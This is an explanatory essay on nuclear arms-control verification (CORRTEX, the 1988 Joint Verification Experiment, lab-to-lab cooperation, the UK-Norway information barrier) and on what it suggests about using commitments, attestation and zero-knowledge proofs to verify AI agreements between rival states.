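R is the radius in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave has travelled about 14.1 metres from a 100-kiloton explosion and about 15.1 metres from a 150-kiloton one. A one-metre error in the cable's position can therefore change the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so technicians survey the hole with lasers or gyroscopes. The formula works only during a short interval in which the type of rock makes little difference. For one small explosion in loose, dry sediment, its estimates averaged only about 60 per cent of the true yield.

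CORRTEX also requires a lot of access to the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment expected foreign teams to spend about ten weeks there before each test. They would have to examine the outside of the canister holding the bomb, because a large or oddly shaped canister can distort the shock wave. Their cables could also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which carries information about the weapon's design. American engineers had built the CORRTEX recorder to avoid capturing that information, and the United States could insist that Soviet equipment do the same.

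The administration proposed using CORRTEX on every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would be better to use a few CORRTEX measurements to calibrate the Soviet site, after which seismic stations would be about as accurate and foreign teams would no longer be needed there. Seismic stations can also help detect secret tests, whereas CORRTEX works only on explosions that the host country invites foreign teams to measure. It would have been little help in policing a much lower limit or a complete ban, both of which were proposed in Congress every year.

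### The Joint Verification Experiment

By December 1987, the Soviet Union had agreed to let the United States use CORRTEX on one or two explosions at its test site. At the Moscow summit the following year, the two governments settled on one explosion in each country. On 17 August 1988, the United States detonated a device code-named Kearsarge about 600 metres underground in Nevada. Later lists put its yield at 140 kilotons. The Soviet Union carried out its explosion at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

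Scientists, technicians and observers from both countries attended each test. Each side measured the other's explosion using hydrodynamic methods, which for the Americans meant CORRTEX, and seismologists recorded the waves for comparison. Each government revealed the yield of one device and let foreign specialists watch it prepare a test. The visitors also needed information about the surrounding rock to interpret their readings.

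Seismic estimates put the Soviet explosion well below the limit. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) recorded it at four stations within 750 kilometres and published the results in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment*. They used waves that travel mainly through the Earth's crust. The hot rock under Nevada affects these waves much less than it affects P waves. They estimated a yield of 118 kilotons from the relation between these waves and yield in Nevada. Another study estimated 112 kilotons from the first movement of the P waves.

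The joint measurement was valuable mainly because it determined the constant, a, that the two sides had disputed. Suppose the cable gives a yield of 120 kilotons and distant stations record a magnitude of 6.01. With b at 0.75, a must be 6.01 − 0.75 × log₁₀(120), or 4.45. The cable measurement has an uncertainty factor of 1.3, so a could still be wrong by about 0.09, but earlier estimates of a had differed by 0.2 or more. Analysts can then apply the corrected formula to every test in similar rock, including tests from years earlier. But one explosion can't calibrate a whole site. Two parts of the Semipalatinsk site differed by about 0.07 magnitude units, enough to change a yield estimate by nearly a quarter.

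Calibration also applies to old recordings, so if the Soviet Union had been testing above the limit, its offer would have helped the United States prove it. The offer was therefore some evidence that it had complied. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point before the experiment, while noting that it was not a technical argument.

On the day of the Semipalatinsk explosion, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive", and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Nobody could have analysed the data from this second test by then, and the administration was promoting its preferred method, so the statement is better evidence of American negotiating aims than of how well the equipment worked.

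The negotiators then returned to Geneva. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new verification protocol that allowed both hydrodynamic and seismic measurement. They ratified the treaty that year, 16 years after signing it. According to an editorial note in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026), recorded for Columbia University, the experiment made this verification possible.

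In 1989 Soviet scientists also published yields for a number of past explosions at Semipalatinsk, and Ringdal (1989) compared them with recordings from a seismic array in Norway. It is unclear whether the joint experiment prompted the Soviet scientists to publish. Russia announced more yields in the early 1990s, and a conference paper, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), found that these yields fitted a re-analysis of the old recordings remarkably well.

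The scientific case that the Soviet Union was observing the limit was thus strong before 1988, but critics could dismiss it as long as it depended on disputed assumptions about rock that Americans had never been allowed to test. The joint experiment gave both governments a measurement they had made themselves, under conditions they had negotiated. It also introduced the two countries' weapons scientists to one another. Jeffrey Hughes, who served on Reagan's National Security Council and conducted the interview for the CNDSI Oral History Project, recalled that Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's atomic energy minister, first met his American counterparts this way. The two countries' laboratories built on the experience in cooperating on warhead safety in the 1990s, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

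### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Scientists outside the American government gained access to Soviet territory two years before the official experiment. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a few high-quality seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the council, worked with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, and recruited seismologists to run the project. The Soviet Union set off chemical explosions of known size nearby so the Americans could study how seismic waves travelled through the area.

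The project's data were most useful for judging whether outsiders could detect very small tests, as a lower limit or a complete ban would require. This was a separate question from the dispute over 150 kilotons. A country might try to hide a very small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. This can weaken slow vibrations by a factor of about 70, but it probably weakens fast ones by a factor of less than 10. Stations that clearly record fast vibrations would therefore make cheating harder.

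The stations recorded three chemical explosions of 0.01 to 0.02 kilotons at distances of 200 to 650 kilometres. The strength of the signals suggested that, where the rock carries seismic waves well, such stations would also record a nuclear explosion of about 3 kilotons muffled by a cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment called these recordings "very impressive", but experts disagreed about how far results from one region applied to the rest of the Soviet Union. Even when stations detect a muffled nuclear test, it can look like an ordinary mine blast.

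Soviet scientists made a return visit in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* reports that the organisers detonated a ton of explosive in each of ten holes in the Nevada desert. More than 150 seismic monitors recorded the waves, including several that the visitors had brought. The organisers said this was the first time Soviet scientists had been able to use their own equipment at such a test in the United States. Cochran concluded that a complete ban would be harder for the Soviet Union to monitor than for the United States, which is consistent with Nevada's hot rock absorbing more of the energy.

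### The Black Sea Experiment

The best-known of these unofficial exchanges concerned missiles on ships. During negotiations on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Soviet Union wanted to limit sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles. The United States refused, arguing that nobody could count nuclear weapons aboard ships. The Federation of American Scientists, a small group founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project, began working with Soviet physicists to study whether instruments could detect a warhead at sea.

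In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launcher on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. They tested several gamma-ray and neutron detectors, including some carried by helicopter. Steve Fetter, an American physicist, helped take the gamma-ray measurements at the launcher. He had written software that identified isotopes from peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum, since each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. The measurements revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons.

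Scientists from the Soviet weapons laboratories had objected to the plan, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, overruled them. Fetter recalled that the Americans were allowed only five minutes. The scientists' concern was reasonable, because a detailed gamma-ray spectrum can reveal something about a warhead's design as well as its presence. Researchers later developed information barriers to deal with this problem.

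The experiment showed that instruments could confirm that a warhead was present at close range when the crew allowed it. Finding a hidden warhead on an uncooperative ship is much harder, since the inspectors may not know where to look and the crew can shield it. The American government did not change its position, and START, signed in 1991, did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles.

The political effect was broader. Three members of Congress and reporters from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were on the trip, which continued to a plutonium production site and a disputed radar station in Siberia. The Soviet Union had traditionally refused on-site inspection, and Fetter believed the visits changed American views of whether it would accept serious verification. Some Soviet weapons scientists told him they had never met an American before.

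### Did the experiments cause the agreement?

Hughes suggested that the Joint Verification Experiment was "perhaps" an outgrowth of the earlier seismic project. The timing fits, since the unofficial stations were operating before the Soviet government accepted CORRTEX. Velikhov is another link between the two, having helped to arrange the stations and later attended the official tests in both countries. However, the White House described the official experiment as an American initiative, and the experiment used a method that had not been part of the scientists' project. The Black Sea Experiment came after both nuclear explosions, so it can't have led to them, but it may have improved the atmosphere in which negotiators finished the 1990 protocol.

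Gorbachev's change of policy probably mattered more than either unofficial exchange. He wanted to slow an arms race that was straining the Soviet Union, and in December 1987 he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which included on-site inspection. The unofficial scientists needed his support to make their measurements. The 1990 protocol could plausibly have been agreed without the *Slava* experiment, which would itself have been unlikely under a Soviet leader who opposed inspection.

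Even with a political opening, negotiators still have to work out what to measure and how. The scientists had worked on these problems while official relations were poor, and they gave Gorbachev a way to demonstrate his new policy before the governments had agreed on anything. Most accounts of their influence come from participants, who have some reason to overestimate it. The evidence supports the modest claim that joint experiments can turn political willingness into workable verification faster than negotiations alone, and perhaps strengthen that willingness a little.

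### Baker's lessons for AI

Baker compared three groups of nuclear agreements: those that stop more countries from acquiring weapons, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans, including the 1974 treaty. The lessons for AI are limited to checking the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips, using mechanisms built into the chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame.

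Secrecy is one of these obstacles. Governments might have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker's optimism also depends on researchers developing secure ways to inspect chips. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would be no more expensive than current nuclear inspections, provided the rules cover only the largest training projects. The remaining obstacle is a lack of legal powers and precedents, which is one reason Baker favours starting with an incomplete system.

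Baker points out that the comparison has an important weakness because governments treat AI security as a lower priority than nuclear security, and so will probably accept less cost and intrusion to verify an agreement. This may change as the risks become more pressing.

In the dispute over Soviet tests, both governments agreed that yield in kilotons was the right thing to measure and disagreed only about how to estimate it. AI developers have no equivalent unit for how dangerous a model is. Data from a calibration explosion also stay useful as long as testing continues in similar rock, whereas a developer can retrain or replace a model within months, and the old test results may not apply to the new one.

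Nuclear explosions are very hard to hide. In July 1985, a seismic array in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. The Joint Verification Experiment improved measurements that each side could already make without the other's permission. Nobody can measure a rival's AI model this way unless the rival has given outsiders access, so developers who want to check one another depend much more on continued cooperation.

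## Cooperation between rival states' laboratories

The Joint Verification Experiment ended in September 1988, but the weapons laboratories involved later worked together for more than twenty years. At a dinner after the Nevada explosion, Vadim Simonenko, who led the Soviet measurements, suggested joint scientific research to Siegfried Hecker, the director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Alla Kassianova describes this in a policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars.

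The main members of the programme, which became known as "lab-to-lab", were three American laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and three Russian institutes, in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Moscow. Sarov and Snezhinsk were closed cities that did not appear on Soviet maps. The joint work did not limit either country's arsenal.

### Science first

In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, American officials feared that its weapons scientists would sell their expertise abroad. Hecker argued that peaceful joint work would make this less likely. James Watkins, the US energy secretary, allowed the laboratories' directors to visit one another in early 1992. He restricted the joint work to pure science because the two governments were already negotiating over nuclear security. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, also gave his approval. The US Department of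 Energy provided no money, so the American laboratories paid for the work from their own research budgets.

Los Alamos and Sarov signed the first contract in October 1992. It covered very strong magnetic fields and pulsed power, which releases stored energy in short, intense bursts. The experiments began in 1993 and continued for fifteen years. Each side contributed equipment or skills that the other lacked. In 1994 Livermore and Snezhinsk agreed to study hot plasmas and possible designs for X-ray lasers.

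The participants give several reasons why starting with science helped. Secrecy had kept the Russians out of international research for decades, so they were eager to have foreign colleagues check their methods. The Americans were curious about what the Russians had achieved. The United States paid, but the scientists on both sides considered the relationship equal. Russian diplomats, by contrast, were reluctant to admit that their country needed help. Working together also let the scientists judge one another's competence and honesty before they discussed anything more sensitive. They told Kassianova that keeping secrets was never difficult, because they always knew what they could not share.

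In January 1994 Los Alamos and Sarov signed a general contract for joint work, so they didn't have to renegotiate the same details for each new project. Charles Curtis, a senior US energy official at the time, wrote in his *Foreword* to a history of the programme that nothing could have happened at such speed or scale without the scientific groundwork.

These accounts come from people who are proud of the programme. It also had advantages besides science. The Russian institutes were short of money, and the Russian state was so weak in 1992 and 1993 that Mikhailov could make such decisions largely on his own.

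### Protecting nuclear material

The Soviet collapse left large stocks of weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium poorly protected. Materials protection, control and accounting means keeping thieves out, restricting who can handle the material, and measuring and recording it so that any loss is noticed. The two governments and the laboratories each tried to introduce it in Russia. *Striking a Balance* (Talmadge, 2005) compares their efforts using documents and interviews with participants.

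The governments began cooperating before the laboratories did. In 1991 the US Congress set aside $400 million to help secure the Soviet arsenal, and about $10 million of that went to protecting nuclear materials. Several American departments had to agree on every negotiating position, so the two sides managed only one significant exchange of views every few months. In September 1993 they agreed to improve security on one production line at Elektrostal, a civilian fuel factory. The line handled low-enriched uranium, which posed almost no risk of ending up in a bomb. The agreement did not cover the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium elsewhere on the site.

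In April 1994 Curtis told the American laboratories to approach their Russian partners directly. The Russians obtained Moscow's approval after a weekend of telephone calls, and within six weeks Hecker signed six contracts at Sarov. He also signed contracts with Snezhinsk and the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research centre in Moscow. At Kurchatov, only a decrepit fence and unarmed night watchmen had protected the highly enriched uranium in one building. By the end of the year the scientists had largely finished a modern security system there. These first projects cost less than $2 million.

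Mikhailov was so impressed by a model system built at Sarov that he had it moved to his headquarters to show other officials. American funding for materials protection rose from about $40 million in 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997. Talmadge rated the sites where each programme started work between 1994 and 1997 by the type and amount of nuclear material they held:

| Importance of the material | Laboratory programme | Government programme |
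|---|---|---|
| High | 5 sites | 1 site |
| Moderate | 4 sites | 7 sites |
| Low | 0 sites | 9 sites |

The comparison makes the laboratories look somewhat better than it should, because the government programme dealt mainly with civilian sites and the laboratories' programme mainly with military ones. But the laboratories had gained access to military sites, which were harder to enter.

Russian law still kept Americans out of the most sensitive buildings, so in 1995 the laboratories agreed on a substitute for visits, called "assurances". Russian officials would certify in writing that the work was complete, and their institutes would supply technical reports, photographs and videos of the equipment in use. This is weaker evidence than a visit, since the host decides what to film, but it was enough for work to begin inside the weapons design institutes at Sarov and Snezhinsk.

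Over twenty years, the United States spent roughly $4 billion on the combined programmes, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. The work improved security at hundreds of locations, and about 10,000 specialists attended training courses.

### Talking about warhead safety

Russian scientists also wanted to discuss the weapons themselves. Russia was bringing home unprecedented numbers of warheads from other former Soviet republics and dismantling them. Dismantling is the most dangerous stage in a warhead's life because its explosives and other materials change with age. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an account by participants from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), reports that Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Sarov, proposed unclassified discussions of warhead safety in December 1992. No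 agreement between the governments covered such talks, so the governments allowed the laboratories to discuss sensitive but unclassified matters while diplomats prepared one.

The laboratories held four symposia between October 1993 and March 1994. They compared methods of estimating the risk of accidents and discussed what to do if workers could no longer be relied on to follow the rules. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Weapons Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which took effect the following June. In March 1996 President Clinton authorised the three American weapons laboratories to work with their Russian counterparts on preserving the skills needed to maintain existing weapons. A protocol that June added research on computation and materials, and on monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests.

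The two sides completed more than 100 projects under the agreement, on subjects such as accident response and wildfires near nuclear facilities. In one meeting, the Americans explained how they used a common solvent instead of mechanical tools to remove explosives stuck to metal parts. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* counts more than 36 further projects on counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001. A Russian safety expert credited the exchanges with prompting new federal regulations on warhead safety. Participants maintain neither side endangered its secrets, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

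### Why the cooperation stalled and ended

Talmadge argues that such cooperation works best when officials set the goals, secure the money and provide political support, while scientists negotiate and run the projects. In her view, the two countries came close to this balance in the mid-1990s and then lost it.

In 1997 several senior supporters, including Curtis, left the US government. Mid-level officials at the Department of Energy merged the laboratory and government programmes and took control. They had some good reasons. Congress held them responsible for a rapidly growing budget, and scientists had sometimes chosen projects to build trust or promote their own laboratory's products, even when other work would have secured material sooner.

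American officials wrote new standards without consulting the Russians and applied them to projects already under way, freezing or cancelling some. In 1999 they rejected Russian assurances and demanded physical access that Russian law did not allow. When Russia refused, they stopped signing contracts for its six most sensitive weapons sites. American spending on materials protection still rose to more than $170 million in 2001.

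Russia tightened control as well. Mikhailov resigned in 1998, the same year Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB, the state security service. Former FSB officials then took senior posts in the atomic energy ministry, and American visitors had to wait six weeks for visas.

Talmadge's evidence counts against a simpler explanation, that the two countries did the easy work first and slowed down when only hard problems remained. She points out that the laboratories had started at some of the most sensitive sites. She also compares the main programme with a smaller one for the Russian navy, in which the same small group of Americans and Russians worked together from the start. In January 2001 American teams still had no physical access to 73 per cent of the buildings at Russia's weapons laboratories, but they could enter every building at the navy's fuel sites. The naval programme received less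 than a tenth of American spending on nuclear material security from 1996 to 1999.

This comparison supports Talmadge's argument but doesn't settle it. The navy had unusual political independence, and a powerful US senator protected the American laboratory leading the work. Official control also tightened just as relations between the two countries worsened, so it may have partly resulted from mistrust.

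Irvin Lindemuth, an American physicist who took part in the joint experiments, put more of the blame on Washington. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, he argued that the United States had rebuffed Russian proposals for joint science and broken promises to expand it. For example, five of the laboratories held successful workshops on computation between 1992 and 1997, but an American official then stopped his office from funding them, although both governments had approved the subject. The Russian laboratory leaders who cared most about joint science also oversaw Russia's part in larger government programmes, so disappointment with the science could make them reluctant to cooperate on those programmes. Lindemuth also feared that the rebuffs might lead Russia to resume nuclear testing. His account helps explain why the scientists lost enthusiasm, but the FSB had its own reasons for opposing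 the programme.

The warhead safety agreement lapsed in 2005. According to CISAC, Washington had imposed more legal conditions and shifted its attention from safety to arms control, while Moscow increasingly resisted having Americans at its sites. In 2013 Russia told the United States that it considered the work on nuclear materials at its own facilities essentially complete. It formally ended that programme in December 2014, nine months after annexing Crimea. Another agreement, signed in September 2013 to support joint nuclear research, remained effectively frozen.

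Curtis observes that many officials on either side could have stopped the cooperation at any time. The scientists' friendships sped up joint work and often led the governments to allow more of it, but the work still needed government permission.

### The American and Chinese laboratories

The United States tried something similar with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the contacts to 1978, when the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia visited Los Alamos. In 1990 Yang arranged for five Americans to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, although the Chinese knew that three of them were connected with intelligence work. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) reports that information from such visits about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons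 more precisely.

In July 1994, according to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), a State Department official asked the Department of Energy to establish scientific contacts with China, and a formal programme followed. Hecker visited China's weapons laboratories that October. He recommended starting with scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust. His hosts told him they wanted to conduct a few more nuclear tests before a ban, but he didn't know they carried one out during the week of his visit.

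The State Department rejected Hecker's broad plan and limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised it, partly because they feared espionage. As a result, the American laboratories lost their close ties with China's weapons scientists. The two countries began holding workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they held a week-long demonstration in Beijing to show Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material.

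The programme collapsed the following year. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. After an investigation, a US House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox alleged in 1999 that China was using scientific exchanges to obtain nuclear secrets. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a reply defending the exchanges, insisted that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. The FBI's main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

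The workshops and joint projects could not have caused the W-88 leak, because they began after the informant came forward. The timing does not rule out the visits of earlier years as a cause. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, proposed resuming the exchanges with less sensitive work.

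### Choosing what to work on with an AI rival

American and Chinese AI researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Their governments have had much less contact, although they held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 and announced a new one in September 2026.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The research may make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It may help the rival catch up. It may expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It may also give the rival an opportunity to cause harm, for example by misusing shared computers. They apply these risks to four areas of research, and the table condenses their reasoning:

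| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | Possible, such as details of chips | Hidden flaws that allow cheating |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable on most topics | No direct access, but states may bend standards |
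| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible for dangerous abilities | Depends on the subject | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

Verification research is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it mainly helps confirm claims that a party has already made. A method of proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model need not make any model better. The parties can also restrict what a check reveals. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed countries to fly over one another's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution.

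The main difficulty is that designing a check may require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips, and an inspector in a data centre may learn about its security. A rival could also hide a flaw in the check and use it to appear compliant. Bucknall and co-authors suggest publishing the designs and rewarding anyone who finds such flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a method of protecting model weights. They mostly record what everyone already knows, and writing them requires no access to anyone's systems. The remaining danger is political, since states often push for standards that favour their own companies.

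Evaluations of dangerous abilities are harder to share than other evaluations. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers must draw out its full abilities, and their techniques can also be useful to developers. For instance, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A good test also gives a rival a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk.

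Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks and leave the benefits to future research, but the safest project may achieve very little. At Elektrostal, the governments chose a production line that involved little sensitive material, and protecting it did almost nothing to prevent theft of material for a bomb. The building at the Kurchatov Institute was more sensitive and much more worth protecting.

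Shared protocols are especially open to this objection, because accepting a protocol that contains only common knowledge and gives nobody access is a weak signal of care. The case for verification research is stronger, because rivals are more likely to trust a method they developed together, although the benefit depends on someone eventually using it.

Low-risk work can be a valuable first step. The magnetic-field experiments helped the laboratories move quickly once they had permission to secure nuclear material, even though the experiments themselves secured none. An equivalent may be harder to find in AI, because safety researchers often work with the same models and methods that companies want to protect, whereas physicists could study magnetic fields without discussing warhead designs.

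The risks also vary within each area, so governments would do better to compare individual projects. Software for running safety tests, such as the British government's Inspect, combines infrastructure and evaluation, the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider more challenging. Yet they expect cooperation on such software to avoid many of the dangers of sharing the tests themselves.

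## Checking a claim without exposing the secret

When American scientists measured the nuclear warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in 1989, the gamma rays that proved it was there also carried information about its design. An information barrier hides such readings from the inspector. It compares them with a criterion both sides have agreed on and shows only whether the object passes.

AI developers similarly want to protect their model weights, and evaluators want to protect their test questions. Most of the tools for this come from cryptography and chip design. Each side has to trust a device the other could have altered, a problem British and Norwegian engineers had already encountered with a portable electronic device.

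### The British and Norwegian device

In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier that inspectors could use to check that states had dismantled their warheads under a possible future treaty. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire any. The engineers therefore had to design the device without discussing anything that would help someone build a bomb. The two governments reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that no nuclear-armed state had tried this kind of research with a non-nuclear one before.

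The device tests whether an object contains weapons-grade plutonium, which is mostly the isotope plutonium-239 with a little plutonium-240. A gamma-ray detector can estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. A state may regard the exact ratio in its warheads as secret, so the device shows only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10 to 1, samples at 14 to 1 and 20 to 1 would both pass, and the inspector could not tell them apart.

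The engineers used cheap, standard components and ran the device on batteries. Each country built a prototype to the same agreed design, according to Hoibraten (2011). They first practised on substitute materials. In autumn 2012 they measured real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, using samples of several hundred grams with a range of ratios. They then changed the device to make it more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. In a laboratory, it can now confirm that weapons-grade plutonium is present. Norway and the United Kingdom still describe it as a research tool, partly because they have not settled how to interpret a result when nobody knows the true ratio.

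An inspector who sees only a device's "pass" or "fail" can't tell a real result from a fake one. If the host had a chance to alter the device, the device might pass everything. If the inspectors brought it, the host has to worry that it secretly stores the readings. Both sides therefore need to examine the device, and neither can be left alone with it afterwards.

To find out what makes a device easier to examine, the engineers wrote its software twice. One version was in Ada, a language that programmers can read fairly easily, but an inspector also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates Ada into instructions for the chip. The other was in assembly code, which is close to the chip's own instructions but laborious to read. Norway and the United Kingdom found that examining equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then guarding it, is elaborate and slow.

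Inspectors also need to be able to trust the containers and seals used with the device. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which played the weapons laboratory of a fictional country. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how they had built the containers for warhead parts. The inspectors couldn't judge whether seals on the containers would hold or whether the hosts could fool a detector, and they left without a workable inspection plan. Even a correct pass would have shown only that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, not that the plutonium came from a warhead.

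Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in a partner's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to notice changes in the partner's behaviour. They argue that verification must produce high confidence even when there is very little trust. AI developers would need to meet the same standard to convince suspicious rivals.

### Fixing a record in advance

The simplest cryptographic tool is a commitment, which lets a party fix a record now and reveal it later. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to find a second file that gives the same string.

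Suppose a developer chooses its safety tests in March but wants to keep them secret until September. It publishes a hash of the test file in March and the file itself in September. A rival can then hash the file and compare the two hashes. If they match, the developer did not swap the hard tests for easier ones after seeing the results. Short or predictable files need an extra step, since a rival who knows the file contains either "yes" or "no" can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

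A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record, but the verifier needs other evidence that the record was accurate and complete in the first place.

Two rivals can also use commitments to choose a random number that neither controls. Each secretly picks a number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are published, they reveal their numbers and add them together. Neither can control the total, because each had to fix its own number before seeing the other's. This is useful when a verifier wants to inspect a random sample and the other side suspects the choice isn't random.

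### Proving which program ran

Attestation lets a computer prove to someone far away which program it is running. Confidential computing depends on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how attestation works in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The computer's owner sees only scrambled data, even if they remove the memory and examine it.

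The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware to the program the user wants to run, and signs a report listing the hashes. Before sending secret data to the enclave, the user sends it a fresh random number, which the report must include so that nobody can reuse an old one. The user then compares the hashes with those of the expected software and sends the data only if they all match.

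The hashes mean little unless the user knows which software they belong to. Developers can solve this with reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the program's public source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. A single honest person who rebuilds the program can then expose the switch if someone has substituted a different one.

Attestation changes whom a user has to trust. The owner of the computer can no longer cheat alone, but it could cheat with the manufacturer's help. Users can't rebuild the lowest layers of software, which the manufacturer keeps secret, and the system fails if the secret numbers leak. Two American companies might be happy to rely on Intel or NVIDIA. A Chinese developer has more reason to worry about an American manufacturer, as an American developer would about a Chinese one.

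Besides protecting a user from the owner of the computer, an enclave can let two users protect their secrets from each other. Cryptographers illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, prints the name of the richer person and then erases everything. Each checks the attestation report and then sends in a number.

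The millionaires can read the whole program before they use it. In an AI evaluation, the program itself may contain secrets, such as how the developer runs its model or how the evaluator scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out sensitive passages, as long as software confirms that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list of ordinary mathematical operations, which can't send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn how the developer combines these operations, but it knows that none of them can leak its questions.

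Companies already sell some of this technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, say the protection reduces speed by less than 5 per cent.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

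A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't require a trusted chip. In a common illustration, a prover has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that they differ. The verifier holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Repeating the test therefore convinces the verifier that the balls differ without revealing which one is red.

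An AI developer could publish a commitment to its model's weights and later prove that a particular answer came from those weights. A customer or rival could then be sure that the developer had not quietly switched models, without learning anything about the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than running the model, because the prover has to turn every calculation in the model into algebra and prove that each one is correct. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, while the run itself would take about a second. Later methods may be faster, but Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to grow beyond trillions of parameters, and training a model takes vastly more computation than running it once. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published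 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative backup to use if they mature.

### Secret questions for a secret model

If an evaluator tests a model through an API, the developer receives the questions in plain text. If the developer later trains a model on them, even by accident, that model's scores will be inflated. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. An evaluator could prevent such leaks by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over the weights.

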